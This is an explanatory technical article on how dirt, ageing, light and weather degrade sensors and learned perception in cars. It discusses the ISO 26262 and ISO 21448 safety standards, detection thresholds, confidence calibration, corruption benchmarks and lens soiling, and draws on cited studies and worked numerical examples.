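# How dirt, ageing, light and weather change learned driving functions

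## How learned driving functions and conventional vehicle electronics are made safe

Many cars now have both learned driving functions and conventional vehicle electronics. A learned driving function is vehicle software whose behaviour comes from training a neural network on data. Pedestrian detection is the usual example, but some networks also plan the vehicle's path. Conventional vehicle electronics are the sensors, controllers and actuators that run explicitly programmed logic, such as the controller of an anti-lock braking system (ABS), which keeps the wheels from locking under hard braking.

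Learned driving functions and conventional vehicle electronics both depend on sensors, many of which are exposed to mud, road salt, stone chips and low sun. Sensor degradation is any loss in the quality of a sensor's signal, whether temporary (mud, glare) or lasting (scratches, ageing). Car makers have long experience in keeping electronics safe, but mostly with parts that break. A camera behind a dirty windscreen usually still works and delivers images at the normal rate. The neural network that processes them still produces outputs in the normal form, but those outputs may be wrong.

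### From light to a braking command

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Light from her coat passes through the windscreen and the lens onto the camera chip, where each pixel converts it into an electrical charge and then into a number. These numbers form a large grid, which is the image, and a new image arrives many times a second. A neural network multiplies and adds the numbers layer by layer, using weights that its developers fixed during training, and produces a short list of objects. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a list, in which each entry contains the object's class, height, width and distance from the car, along with a time stamp and a confidence level.

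In many systems, explicit logic takes over from here. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that driver assistance such as collision protection reacts only when the information agrees over several measurement cycles. A phantom object in a single image therefore does not normally trigger the brakes. If the pedestrian stays on the list, planning software calculates the time left before the car reaches them, which is just under three seconds for 40 metres at 13.9 metres per second. If that time falls below a set limit, the planner requests a deceleration, the brake controller raises the hydraulic pressure, and ABS intervenes if a wheel is about to lock. The conventional electronics at the end of this chain carry out the request whether or not it is correct.

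Berk and colleagues count four kinds of mistake in the list: a missed object, a phantom object, a large error in position or speed, and a wrong class, such as a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian.

Cameras usually work alongside other sensors, such as radar and lidar. A camera measures brightness and colour in each direction, and software has to infer distance from the image. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the echo's delay and closing speed from its shift in frequency. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points.

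### Who watches the road

How much a wrong list matters depends on whether anybody is checking it. In driver assistance the driver supervises and remains responsible for noticing the pedestrian. In automated driving the system has to cope alone, at least for a while. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), uses six levels in its standard ISO 21448, which it took over from the engineering society SAE:

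| Level | Operational design domain | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | None | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, assistance | Limited | Shared by driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | Limited | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | Limited | System | System | User who is ready to take over |
| 4, high | Limited | System | System | System |
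| 5, full | Unlimited | System | System | System |

The operational design domain covers the roads, speeds, light and weather for which developers designed the system. Fallback means slowing down, handing over to the driver, or stopping when the system can no longer drive normally. Automatic emergency braking, the function in the pedestrian example, counts as Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment, but ISO 21448 still covers it.

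The important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. Up to Level 2, an attentive driver can make up for a missed pedestrian. At Level 3 the driver may be doing something else and needs time to return to the task, and at Level 4 the system cannot rely on a driver. Aslam and colleagues describe most present systems as fail-safe, meaning they can switch the car to a safe state, for example with an emergency stop. They argue that future systems will have to be fail-operational, because a car at motorway speed often cannot reach a safe state immediately and must keep driving with whatever still works until it can.

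### Specification, diagnosis, safe state

Conventional vehicle electronics come under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, which means protection against hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) sets out the standard's distinction between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. An error is a difference between a measured or computed value and the correct one. A failure occurs when a component stops performing its function as required.

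Engineers start by identifying hazards, such as the brakes coming on unprompted. For each hazard, they assess how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether the driver could still control the car. These assessments give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Engineers then write a specification for each component and can test the component against it over stated ranges of temperature, vibration and supply voltage. They also estimate each component's failure rate and add diagnostics that check for faults listed in advance.

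According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach the safe state must be shorter than the time from the fault to the hazardous event. Under ISO 26262-5, the hardware part of the standard (ISO, 2018), a mechanism that controls the fault but misses this deadline does not count in the safety calculation.

### A broken wire on a wheel-speed sensor

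The wheel-speed sensor of an ABS is a very good example of the scheme. A ring of magnets with alternating poles turns with the wheel, and a sensor next to it produces pulses whose frequency rises in proportion to wheel speed, according to Mitsubishi Motors' *Diagnostic Procedure Correction for Wheel Speed Sensor Circuit* (2023). HELLA's *Check and change ABS and wheel speed sensors* describes the modern, active type, in which the ABS control unit supplies the sensor with a defined voltage and the sensor returns its signal as a current.

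Such a sensor draws some current even while the wheel stands still. If the wire breaks, the current drops to zero, which never happens with a working sensor. The control unit can therefore detect the fault without knowing how fast the wheel is really turning. In the Mitsubishi system, the unit monitors the voltage in each sensor circuit and stores a fault code when it detects an open or short circuit. During driving, it also checks for irregular changes in the signal and for a reading that stays high, and stores a different code for these.

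In an older car covered by Saab's workshop instructions, *Rear-wheel sensors*, an open circuit produces a fault code, lights the ABS lamp and disables the ABS, but the driver still has ordinary brakes. UN Regulation No 13-H, available on EUR-Lex, sets requirements for this safe state. An electrical failure or sensor anomaly that affects the ABS must light a yellow warning. If the car cannot detect a sensor anomaly at standstill, it must do so by the time it exceeds 10 km/h, or 15 km/h if a wheel is not turning. After a single electrical failure that affects only the ABS, the brakes must keep at least 80 per cent of the prescribed performance, which requires a mean deceleration of at least 5.15 m/s² and a stop from 100 km/h within 85 metres.

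A pedestrian detector can fail without producing an impossible value. If a smeared windscreen makes the network miss a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, the object list is empty, which is also the correct output when nobody is there. Even if the system did notice the problem, switching off the camera would be a poor safe state for a car with no human driver.

Dirt and drift also affect conventional sensors. Vehicle Service Pros' *Scoping out ABS wheel speed sensors* reports that dirt commonly collects on these sensors and weakens the signal, and that metal filings on the sensor's magnet can make it erratic. Mitsubishi Motors lists an excessive gap between sensor and magnet ring among the causes of an irregular signal. A case record from Stellantis (2025) links a lit ABS lamp to intermittent or implausible wheel-speed signals. However, a bad wheel-speed signal is often easy to recognise,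 because a car's four wheels turn at nearly the same speed on a straight road and no wheel can jump from 50 km/h to zero and back within a few milliseconds.

### What the hardware targets count

For random hardware failures ISO 26262 sets numerical targets. The unit is the FIT (failures in time), one failure in a billion hours. Texas Instruments' *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020) lists three targets for ASIL D:

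- a single-point fault metric of at least 99 per cent
- a latent fault metric of at least 90 per cent
- at most 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal

A safety goal is a top-level requirement such as "no unintended full braking". The single-point fault metric starts from the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware and asks what share of it cannot violate the goal directly, either because the fault is harmless in that respect or because a safety mechanism covers it:

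single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of uncovered faults that directly violate the goal ÷ total failure rate)

The latent fault metric concerns faults that have no effect on their own and stay hidden, such as a failed backup circuit that nobody notices until the main circuit also fails.

In a hypothetical example, hardware with a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT and a metric of 99 per cent has 10 FIT uncovered. That uses the whole budget of 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, before double faults are counted. Suppliers have to share this budget. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a ready-made control unit that takes 3 FIT, leaving 7 for everything else. For one car, a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour over 10,000 hours of driving gives a chance of failure of about one in 10,000.

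These numbers are calculations from component data and fault trees, and have not been confirmed by observing a hundred million hours of driving. Texas Instruments notes that the metrics also exclude systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design, development or manufacture. For example, a programming error in a brake controller is present in every car of the series from the first day but adds nothing to the FIT figure. According to *SISSA* (2024), a paper on monitoring a vehicle's internal data traffic, such failures are hard to quantify with probabilities, so ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development instead. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives an example from software architecture, where the standard highly recommends graceful degradation for ASIL C and adds independent parallel redundancy for ASIL D.

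The other omission matters more for learned functions. According to its scope, ISO 26262-5 "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems" (electrical and electronic systems). Nominal performance includes how well a camera network detects pedestrians when all its hardware works, so a car could meet all three targets and still fail to detect people at dusk.

### Parts that wear out

Engineers describe how failure rates change with age using a bathtub curve, which starts high because of manufacturing flaws, stays low for a long period of random failures, and rises as parts wear out. Calculations commonly assume the constant rate of the middle period, and designers choose components that should not reach the final rise within the car's planned life. *SISSA* does not assume a constant rate, on the grounds that failure rates of automotive products correlate significantly with time in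 use or distance driven.

The hourly target does not clearly show a rise in the failure rate late in a system's life. In the second edition of the standard, the target is an average over the operational lifetime, as *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) describes. A system with a failure rate of 5 FIT for 9,000 hours and 40 FIT for the last 1,000 averages 8.5 FIT. This is within the ASIL D limit, although the system fails at four times the permitted rate in the last tenth of its life. The calculation also does not cover a car that stays on the road beyond its planned life.

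A worn-out circuit eventually produces a fault that diagnostics can look for, but a windscreen scratched by many winters of grit may never produce one.

### Hazardous with nothing broken

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even when a system has none of the faults covered by ISO 26262. The causes ISO lists include a function's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input or to diverse environmental conditions. ISO says these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

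Two terms are central to the standard. A performance insufficiency is a limit of a system that works as built, such as a sensor whose range is too short for the situation. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns this limit into hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The performance insufficiency is the low accuracy of the perception, and the triggering condition is whatever about that stretch of road led to the error. Aslam and colleagues describe a more serious case from 2016, when neither a Tesla on Autopilot nor its driver noticed a lorry with white sides against a brightly lit sky. They do not attribute the failure to a broken part.

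The minimal risk condition is the counterpart of the safe state. It lowers the risk when the car cannot complete its trip, for example by a stop at the roadside. ISO leaves out older functions like stability control and airbags, for which well-trusted test methods already exist.

Aslam and colleagues object that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both assume a complete specification, whereas a learned pedestrian detector has a large set of training images instead. The objection is slightly unfair to ISO 21448, which explicitly treats an incomplete specification as a source of hazard. But the practical difficulty remains, because a tester can check a wheel-speed sensor against its data sheet but has no equivalent description of a pedestrian. Berk and colleagues add that the usual statistical formulas for rare errors require a constant error rate and independent errors. Perception meets neither condition,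 since weather and dirt change the error rate, and a low sun that spoils one measurement will probably spoil the next.

Sensor degradation does not fit neatly under either standard. ISO 26262 clearly covers a cracked circuit board inside the camera, and ISO 21448 covers fog. A scratched windscreen is harder to classify because it is a lasting change to the car, like a fault, yet no electronic part has failed. ISO 21448 partly addresses such cases. It mentions the optical properties of the windscreen as relevant to a camera's safety, and gives a sensor blocked by ice as an example of a condition that calls for a fallback. It also includes the system's own sensing capabilities in the operational design domain. On that reading, a car whose camera has become hazy may be outside its domain on a road and in weather that it handled properly when new.

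## How a changed sensor signal changes what a network reports

Developers train a pedestrian detector by feeding it labelled images and adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels. The trained network usually also works on new images that resemble the training images. It still produces an answer for an image unlike any of those, but training did little to determine that answer.

A hazy windscreen makes every image less like the training images. It scatters light across the picture, so a pedestrian's dark coat and the bright road behind her both look greyer. The network's first layers respond to edges, which are differences between neighbouring pixels, and the haze makes these differences smaller. Later layers combine the weakened edges into outlines and the outlines into objects. None of these steps checks whether the image resembles the training data.

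Distribution shift is the difference between the data a network learned from and the data it receives in use. It is one of 14 safety concerns for deep learning that engineers at the supplier Bosch listed in 2023, building on nine from 2020. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, group ageing sensors with changing seasons and new fashions because all alter the network's input after the car leaves the factory. They also warn that a mismatch can exist from the first day, for example when developers record training images with one camera and the production car carries another. Their list covers only networks that perceive the surroundings, not those that plan a path directly from images.

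### What an average accuracy hides

The quantity that matters for safety is conditional. P(miss | object, distance, condition) is the probability that the network misses an object, given what the object is, how far away it is, and the state of the sensor, light and weather. The overall miss rate is an average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each case occurs. For one type of object at one distance:

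P(miss) = sum over all conditions of P(miss | condition) × P(condition)

The following numbers are invented, for pedestrians 40 metres ahead and two versions of a network:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Missed by version A | Missed by version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 94% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Rainy night | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Low sun through a scratched windscreen | 1% | 40% | 80% |
| All encounters | 100% | 2.09% | 2.02% |

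The maker can truthfully claim about 98 per cent accuracy for both versions. Version B has the slightly better average, although it misses four out of five pedestrians in low sun. Abrecht and colleagues point out that an average may also understate how well a network performs where it matters, if the test gives distant objects the same weight as near ones.

Real measurements show differences at least this large. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, drove a car with a camera towards a red saloon and a pedestrian dummy on a Virginia test track with artificial rain. They then ran five ready-made detectors, none of them trained for this track, on the same images. For each image they multiplied the detector's confidence by the overlap between its box and the true outline box. From these products they calculated the farthest distance at which detection was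 still reliable, and averaged it over many definitions of "reliable". The results for the saloon, in metres, were:

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

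The best and worst detectors on a clear day swapped places on a rainy night, so choosing by the clear-day result would have meant picking the wrong one for the night. Distance matters just as much. On the rainy night, GLIP's average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for how completely and correctly a detector finds objects) was 0.29 over all images. It was 0.97 where the saloon appeared large in the image and 0.05 where it appeared small, so the overall score represents neither case.

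These are results for one car and one dummy, so the distances are best used to compare detectors. The rain rate is also uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues give it as 64 mm/h in one place and describe nominal rates of 20 and 40 mm/h in another.

### From 0.62 to 0.41

A detector gives each possible object a score and passes on only the objects that score above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a pedestrian scores 0.62 through a clean windscreen but 0.41 through a dirty one. A small change in the image has then removed her from the object list.

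The objects at risk of being dropped are those whose scores were already near the threshold, typically distant, small or partly hidden ones. Many detectors calculate a number z, which can take any value, and turn it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0.62 corresponds to z = 0.49 and a score of 0.41 to z = −0.36, so the dirt has lowered z by 0.85. If the same dirt lowers z by the same amount for a closer pedestrian who scored 0.95, her score drops only to 0.89 and the detector still reports her. In practice, dirt won't lower z equally for every object.

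An object whose score is near the threshold can also flicker on and off the list of detections. In a motorway recording by Jiang and colleagues, a detector's confidence in a car ahead stayed at 0.90 or more at close range. From about 70 metres it fluctuated and briefly fell to 0.24, although the car was in view the whole time. With a threshold of 0.4, the car would repeatedly drop off the list and return. Many assistance systems brake only after several consistent measurements, so they have to start again when a detection drops out.

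A lower threshold would keep more real objects on the list but also let through more phantoms. Jiang and colleagues recommend low thresholds for emergency braking for pedestrians, because missing a pedestrian is worse than detecting a phantom. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US standards institute NIST chose a high threshold in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They required a mean confidence of 0.75 from five detectors, partly to avoid false alarms and erratic driving.

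In their simulation a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). They calculate the stopping distance in metres from speed s in km/h, reaction time r in seconds and friction f:

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

With one second of reaction time and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), this gives about 26 metres. The study used 25.55 metres, so the detectors have to be confident before the car is that close to the sign and stay confident from then on. They met this requirement in clear weather with a fully visible sign. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, mean confidence was practically zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only when the car was closer than 13.55 metres. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later, and reached 0.75 at about 12.55 metres. In another run, with heavy rain by day, it rose in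 sudden steps.

Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance for the rainy runs as well. Their formula gives about 51 metres for a wet road with f = 0.25, so in real rain a detector would have to reach sufficient confidence much earlier than their test required. On the other hand, all five detectors had been trained on ordinary photographs, so the simulator's artificial images were themselves a distribution shift. Vassilev and colleagues did confirm a performance loss with a real car, but only in a limited set of drives.

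A gradual loss at the input can cause an abrupt loss at the output. The abrupt change comes from the threshold, which is a line of explicit code. Sensors without neural networks can fail in a similar way. When the gap between a wheel-speed sensor and its magnet ring grows, the pulses weaken gradually until the circuit stops counting them, and the measured speed drops to zero. Engineers can measure the permitted gap once and put it in a data sheet, but the amount of dirt that stops the network from reporting a pedestrian depends on the pedestrian, her distance and the background.

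### Fault codes, confidence and updates

The most important difference in practice is that a sensor can degrade without producing a fault code, but this is a matter of degree. A temperature sensor that reads three degrees too low also sends a valid value, and a car can detect the error only by comparing that value with something else. Comparison is harder for a camera because no simple rule gives the number of pedestrians who should be in view, whereas a wheel-speed sensor can be checked against three others.

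Another difference concerns the confidence score, which a system could use as a probability if it were calibrated, meaning that 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Abrecht and colleagues report that the confidence of neural networks is typically poorly calibrated and needs explicit correction, and that the correction gets worse on data unlike the training data. They also reject a common reading of the scores from a classifier with a fixed set of classes. Such a classifier divides its confidence among the classes it knows, so it assigns even something it has never encountered to one of them, possibly with a high score.

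Confidence scores can be well calibrated on average and still be too high when the lens is dirty. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 detections with a score of 0.8, 900 come from a clean lens and 100 from a dirty one. If 756 of the first group and 44 of the second are correct, the total is 800 and the calibration looks perfect. However, only 44 per cent of the detections through the dirty lens are correct, despite their score of 0.8.

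In the tests on the Virginia track and in the NIST simulation, confidence mostly fell as conditions got worse, which is at least a usable warning. But a missed object doesn't appear in the list of detections, so it has no confidence score to check. Agreement between several networks can also mislead. In one clear-weather run, Vassilev and colleagues changed the colour, contrast and texture of the stop sign. At about 31 metres, the mean confidence fell to roughly 0.15 and the spread between the five detectors narrowed, so they agreed even though all of them were close to missing a sign in plain view. They may have agreed partly because all five had learned from the same collection of photographs.

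How much harm a condition does also depends on the object. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning*, describe why some road users are hard to recognise even with a clean camera. Wheelchair users have a low profile and resemble small vehicles or fixed obstacles, and luggage or an umbrella can hide the outline of a body. Labelled images of these groups are scarce, so a network has learned less that could help it recognise them in a degraded image.

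Combined conditions can have unexpected effects. On the rainy night in Virginia, streetlights increased the reliable detection distance for the saloon with four of the five detectors, but reduced it for the pedestrian dummy with all five. With GLIP, the distance for the dummy fell from 24.2 to 13.6 metres. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho that gave it a visible halo, so a person in ordinary clothes might be even harder to detect. The NIST runs show that effects don't simply add up. The ambulance alone delayed confident detection to 13.55 metres, and adding cloud, rain, fog and darkness delayed it further, to between 11 and 12 metres. The ambulance therefore caused most of the delay, although Vassilev and colleagues treat the result as a case of compounding.

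Operating conditions can also interact in conventional parts, such as heat combined with low supply voltage. Engineers can usually cover these interactions by testing the extremes, because only a few quantities matter. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains more than six million numbers, and no test programme can cover all their combinations.

A software update may make pedestrian detection better or worse, even with the same camera behind the same scratched windscreen. This can happen because, as Abrecht and colleagues describe, two networks can score equally well on the developers' test and still have completely different, non-obvious weaknesses. For instance, training that protects a network against deliberately manipulated images can make it less robust to some ordinary disturbances. None of the work described here followed a real car through an update. The change from version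 A to version B in the invented table illustrates what such an update could look like, and the reversed ranking of Deformable DETR and GLIP makes it plausible.

Retraining a network may change millions of weights at once, so tests from before the update are weak evidence of how the car will behave in a particular condition afterwards. To find out, the maker would have to repeat the tests in each condition, including with worn sensors. An update to a brake controller can also change how a car behaves, and can contain mistakes, but its developers can compare the old and new programs line by line and concentrate their tests on what has changed.

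### Testing with artificial damage

Waiting for fog, snow and failing sensors is slow, so researchers usually take a public dataset with known object positions and alter its images and lidar data with software. They add random noise to the pixel values of camera images, blur the images, or draw snow and fog over them. They delete or displace lidar points, or cut out part of the lidar's field of view. Then they compare the object detector's scores on the clean and altered data.

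The widely used sets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C contain corrupted versions of the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes. They draw on 27 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a harsher series of corruptions based on nuScenes. It cuts the lidar from 32 beams to as few as one, narrows its view from 360 degrees to as little as 60, and reduces the number of cameras from six to one. It also applies snow, fog and motion blur to cameras and lidar at the same time, which is closer to real weather than corrupting only one. Some simulations follow the physics more closely. According to *OmniLiDAR* (2026), researchers have modelled the optical effect of fog on a laser beam and extended the method to falling snow.

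Some of the newest scores come from Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*. They compared detectors on nuScenes-C, including their own, RoboDistill, which combines cameras and lidar. The score is mean average precision (mAP), the average precision averaged over all classes of object. Each corrupted value below is also an average over the five levels of severity:

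| Condition | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | RoboFusion (both) | RoboDistill, largest version (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Snow | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Rain | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Strong sunlight | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Narrowed lidar view | – | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Artificial snow lowers the camera detector's score by 86 per cent and hardly affects the lidar detector. Fog lowers the lidar detector's score more than any other weather condition does. The detectors that combine both sensors lose little in any weather, but a narrowed lidar view lowers their score by a third or more even though the cameras still work, so a second sensor does not always make up for the loss of the first.

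RoboDistill performed well on corrupted data, but Song and colleagues had pretrained its image part on all the corruption types in the benchmark, even though they present the corruptions as data outside the network's experience. On the corrupted KITTI data, this pretraining raised the score for cars in rain to 0.87, from 0.57 with the general-purpose image network it started from. For a thinned-out lidar cloud it made almost no difference (0.85 in both cases after rounding). This is good evidence that training can greatly change robustness to one condition but not another, without any change to the sensors. We can't infer from these results how RoboDistill would perform under a disturbance that its developers had not thought of.

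*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) uses a training set with one corrupted copy for every clean lidar recording. Its test uses the same six types of corruption, at severity 4 of 5. The paper usefully separates results for objects up to 30 metres away, from 30 to 50 metres, and beyond 50 metres. But it tests all six corruptions in one mixed pass, so the average could hide a failure on one of them.

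Another weakness is that, as Song and colleagues note, the severity levels do not correspond to physical units such as snowfall or visibility. A maker cannot turn "fog, severity 3" into a rule that the system must hand over control when visibility falls below 80 metres. None of the 27 corruptions is mud on a lens or a scratched windscreen, so measuring the effects of those conditions requires real dirt and wear.

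### Whether artificial corruptions predict real ones

The strong-sunlight row in the table gives reason for doubt because the camera detector scores the same as on clean data. Anyone who has driven towards a low sun would expect it to score worse. The simulated sun was probably too mild, or too unlike real glare.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested the matter directly. They used segmentation networks, which assign a class such as road or person to every pixel, all trained on street scenes from the dataset Cityscapes. They measured each network once on images with 15 artificial corruptions at medium severity and once on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Then they calculated how closely the two sets of scores move together, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means none:

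| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are, with exceptions, a reliable proxy for comparing networks. That seems a little generous, because a correlation of 0.76 means that the artificial scores account for about 58 per cent of the variation in the real ones, and for fog only 12 per cent. Oddly, pasting pictures of frost over an image predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does. The weak result for night is less surprising, because changing an image's brightness does not reproduce the headlights, image noise and deep shadows that come with night.

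A high correlation would mean that networks which do well on artificial snow tend to do well on real snow. It would not show what share of pedestrians they miss in real snow, which is the most important number. All the networks could be twice as bad on real snow as on artificial snow without changing the correlation. The study also covers only segmentation, so its findings may not apply to detectors or lidar.

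Real recordings are therefore necessary, but they take a lot of work to collect. The DENSE dataset, which *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses alongside KITTI-C, took more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. It includes real fog with visibility between 20 and 100 metres, plus 1,500 samples from a fog chamber. Visibility figures in metres can be used directly in the description of an operational design domain. *WeatherGen* (2025) says that building a bad-weather lidar dataset of about a thousand frames takes years, and proposes a network that generates the data instead. It reports that its generated snow is closer to real snow than conventionally simulated snow is, based on a plot in which the generated points lie nearer the real ones. Independent tests on detection would be more convincing.

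### What "adaptive" can mean

People call a driving function adaptive for different reasons. Developers may have trained the network for bad conditions before the car was sold. The maker may send out a new network later, based on data from cars on the road. Or the car may adjust the network while driving, so it is no longer exactly the network the maker tested.

*WILD SAM* (2026) adapts a lidar detector during development to real rain and snow, using recordings in which nobody has marked the objects by hand. An existing detector produces provisional labels, software filters out weather noise, and the developers then train on these recordings together with simulated weather. The paper reports better results on real bad-weather data. The maker can bring such gains to cars already on the road with an update. However, every car of the series normally receives the same network, whether its windscreen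 is new or ten years old, so the update helps the older car only if the maker's data include worn windscreens.

Adjusting the network's input on each vehicle could compensate for the condition of its windscreen. A simple method uses normalisation, a step in many networks that subtracts the average from a value and divides by the standard deviation (the typical spread). In a hypothetical camera, brightness averages 100 with a standard deviation of 40, and a reflective strip on a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 180. The network receives (180 − 100) / 40 = 2. If haze halves every brightness value and then adds 60, the strip falls to 150, and with the old settings the network receives (150 − 100) / 40 = 1.25. If the car measures the new average of 110 and the new standard deviation of 20 and uses those instead, the network again receives (150 − 110) / 20 = 2, without any retraining.

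But the camera chip also produces random noise, say with a standard deviation of 4, which the haze does not reduce. In the normalised image, this noise was 4 / 40 = 0.1 before the haze and is 4 / 20 = 0.2 after the adjustment. If the windscreen deteriorates further and contrast halves again, the strip still has a value of 2, but the noise rises to 0.4. A monitor that checks only the average brightness and contrast of the normalised image does not detect the problem, even though the pedestrian becomes harder to distinguish from the noise each time. Eventually the network fails to detect the pedestrian, perhaps quite suddenly, after a long period in which the adjustment hid the decline.

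Retraining on the vehicle would carry a bigger risk. If the car used its own detections as labels, a wheelchair user it had missed because of the hazy camera would count as background, and the network would learn to miss similar people. Developers can check such labels against a trusted set, but a customer's car has no equivalent check.

The size of the adjustment can also be used to measure how much the sensor signal has changed. In the example, the standard deviation fell from 40 to 20, and a similar fall that lasted over many days and roads would point to a worn or dirty windscreen. Engine controllers already learn a correction to the fuel quantity as parts drift, and store a fault code when the correction exceeds a limit. A camera system could do the same with its contrast correction, provided the maker has measured how large the correction can get before the network starts to miss pedestrians.

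## Dirt, water and ice on sensors

A correction that a car learns over many days can keep up with a windscreen that slowly turns hazy, but it doesn't help when a lorry throws slush over the front of the car. Dirt and water can spoil a sensor's signal within a second, and the next wash may remove them. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020), a paper on dirty car cameras, states that the main difference between soiling and bad weather is that a cleaning system can reverse only the soiling.

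The forward-facing camera usually sits behind the windscreen, where the wipers can clear its view. The surround-view cameras on the outside of the car have no such protection, as *WoodScape* (2019) points out. Tyres splash mud and water onto their lenses and the wind deposits dust, according to *Let's Get Dirty* (2019).

### Why a small speck spoils a wide patch

A car's camera focuses on things many metres away, so a speck of mud on its lens appears as a blurred dark patch rather than a sharp dot. Light from each point on a distant pedestrian arrives as a bundle of nearly parallel rays as wide as the lens opening, and the lens focuses the bundle to one point in the image. A speck smaller than the opening blocks only part of this bundle and part of the bundles from neighbouring directions, so the pedestrian and everything around her look darker.

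In a hypothetical camera, the lens opening is 2 mm wide, and a speck 1 mm wide sits on a cover 10 mm in front of it. The speck dims a patch of the image about 17 degrees wide, blocking up to a quarter of the light. A pedestrian 40 metres away is about 2.5 degrees tall. If the speck grows to 3 mm, the dimmed patch widens to 28 degrees and its centre goes completely dark over nearly 6 degrees, enough to hide the pedestrian. On a windscreen 50 mm from the lens, the original speck would affect only about 3 degrees, so the gap between lens and cover matters a lot. The dataset *CLP* varies this gap, with real images taken through lens protectors that carry mud, water drops or condensation.

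A thin layer of mud on a camera lets some light through and scatters it, which blurs the scene and lowers its contrast. A water drop acts as a small, strongly curved lens. It bends light from the sky or the kerb into the part of the image where a pedestrian should be, so the network receives edges in the wrong places. *WoodScape* classifies mud and dust as opaque and water and ice as transparent, but notes that water often makes parts of the image opaque in practice.

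Dirt also differs in how long it stays in one place. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) separates thick mud, which dries quickly and stays put, from water and foam, which move across the image. A moving drop may interrupt a detection briefly, while dried mud can block the same part of the camera's view for a whole journey.

### A leaf on the lens

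Wan, Keen and colleagues measured what a damaged or covered lens does to a detector on the road. Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025), in *VALISENS*, describe a German testbed in which cars and roadside sensors share what they detect. For this experiment they used a detector from the widely used YOLO family, which finds all objects in a single pass over the image, and set up three lens conditions:

| Lens | Images | mAP | F1 score |
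|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Broken | 50 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Partly covered by a leaf | 51 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The F1 score combines the share of real objects that the detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. If both shares are equal, a score of 0.34 means the detector finds about one object in three, compared with about three in four through the clear lens.

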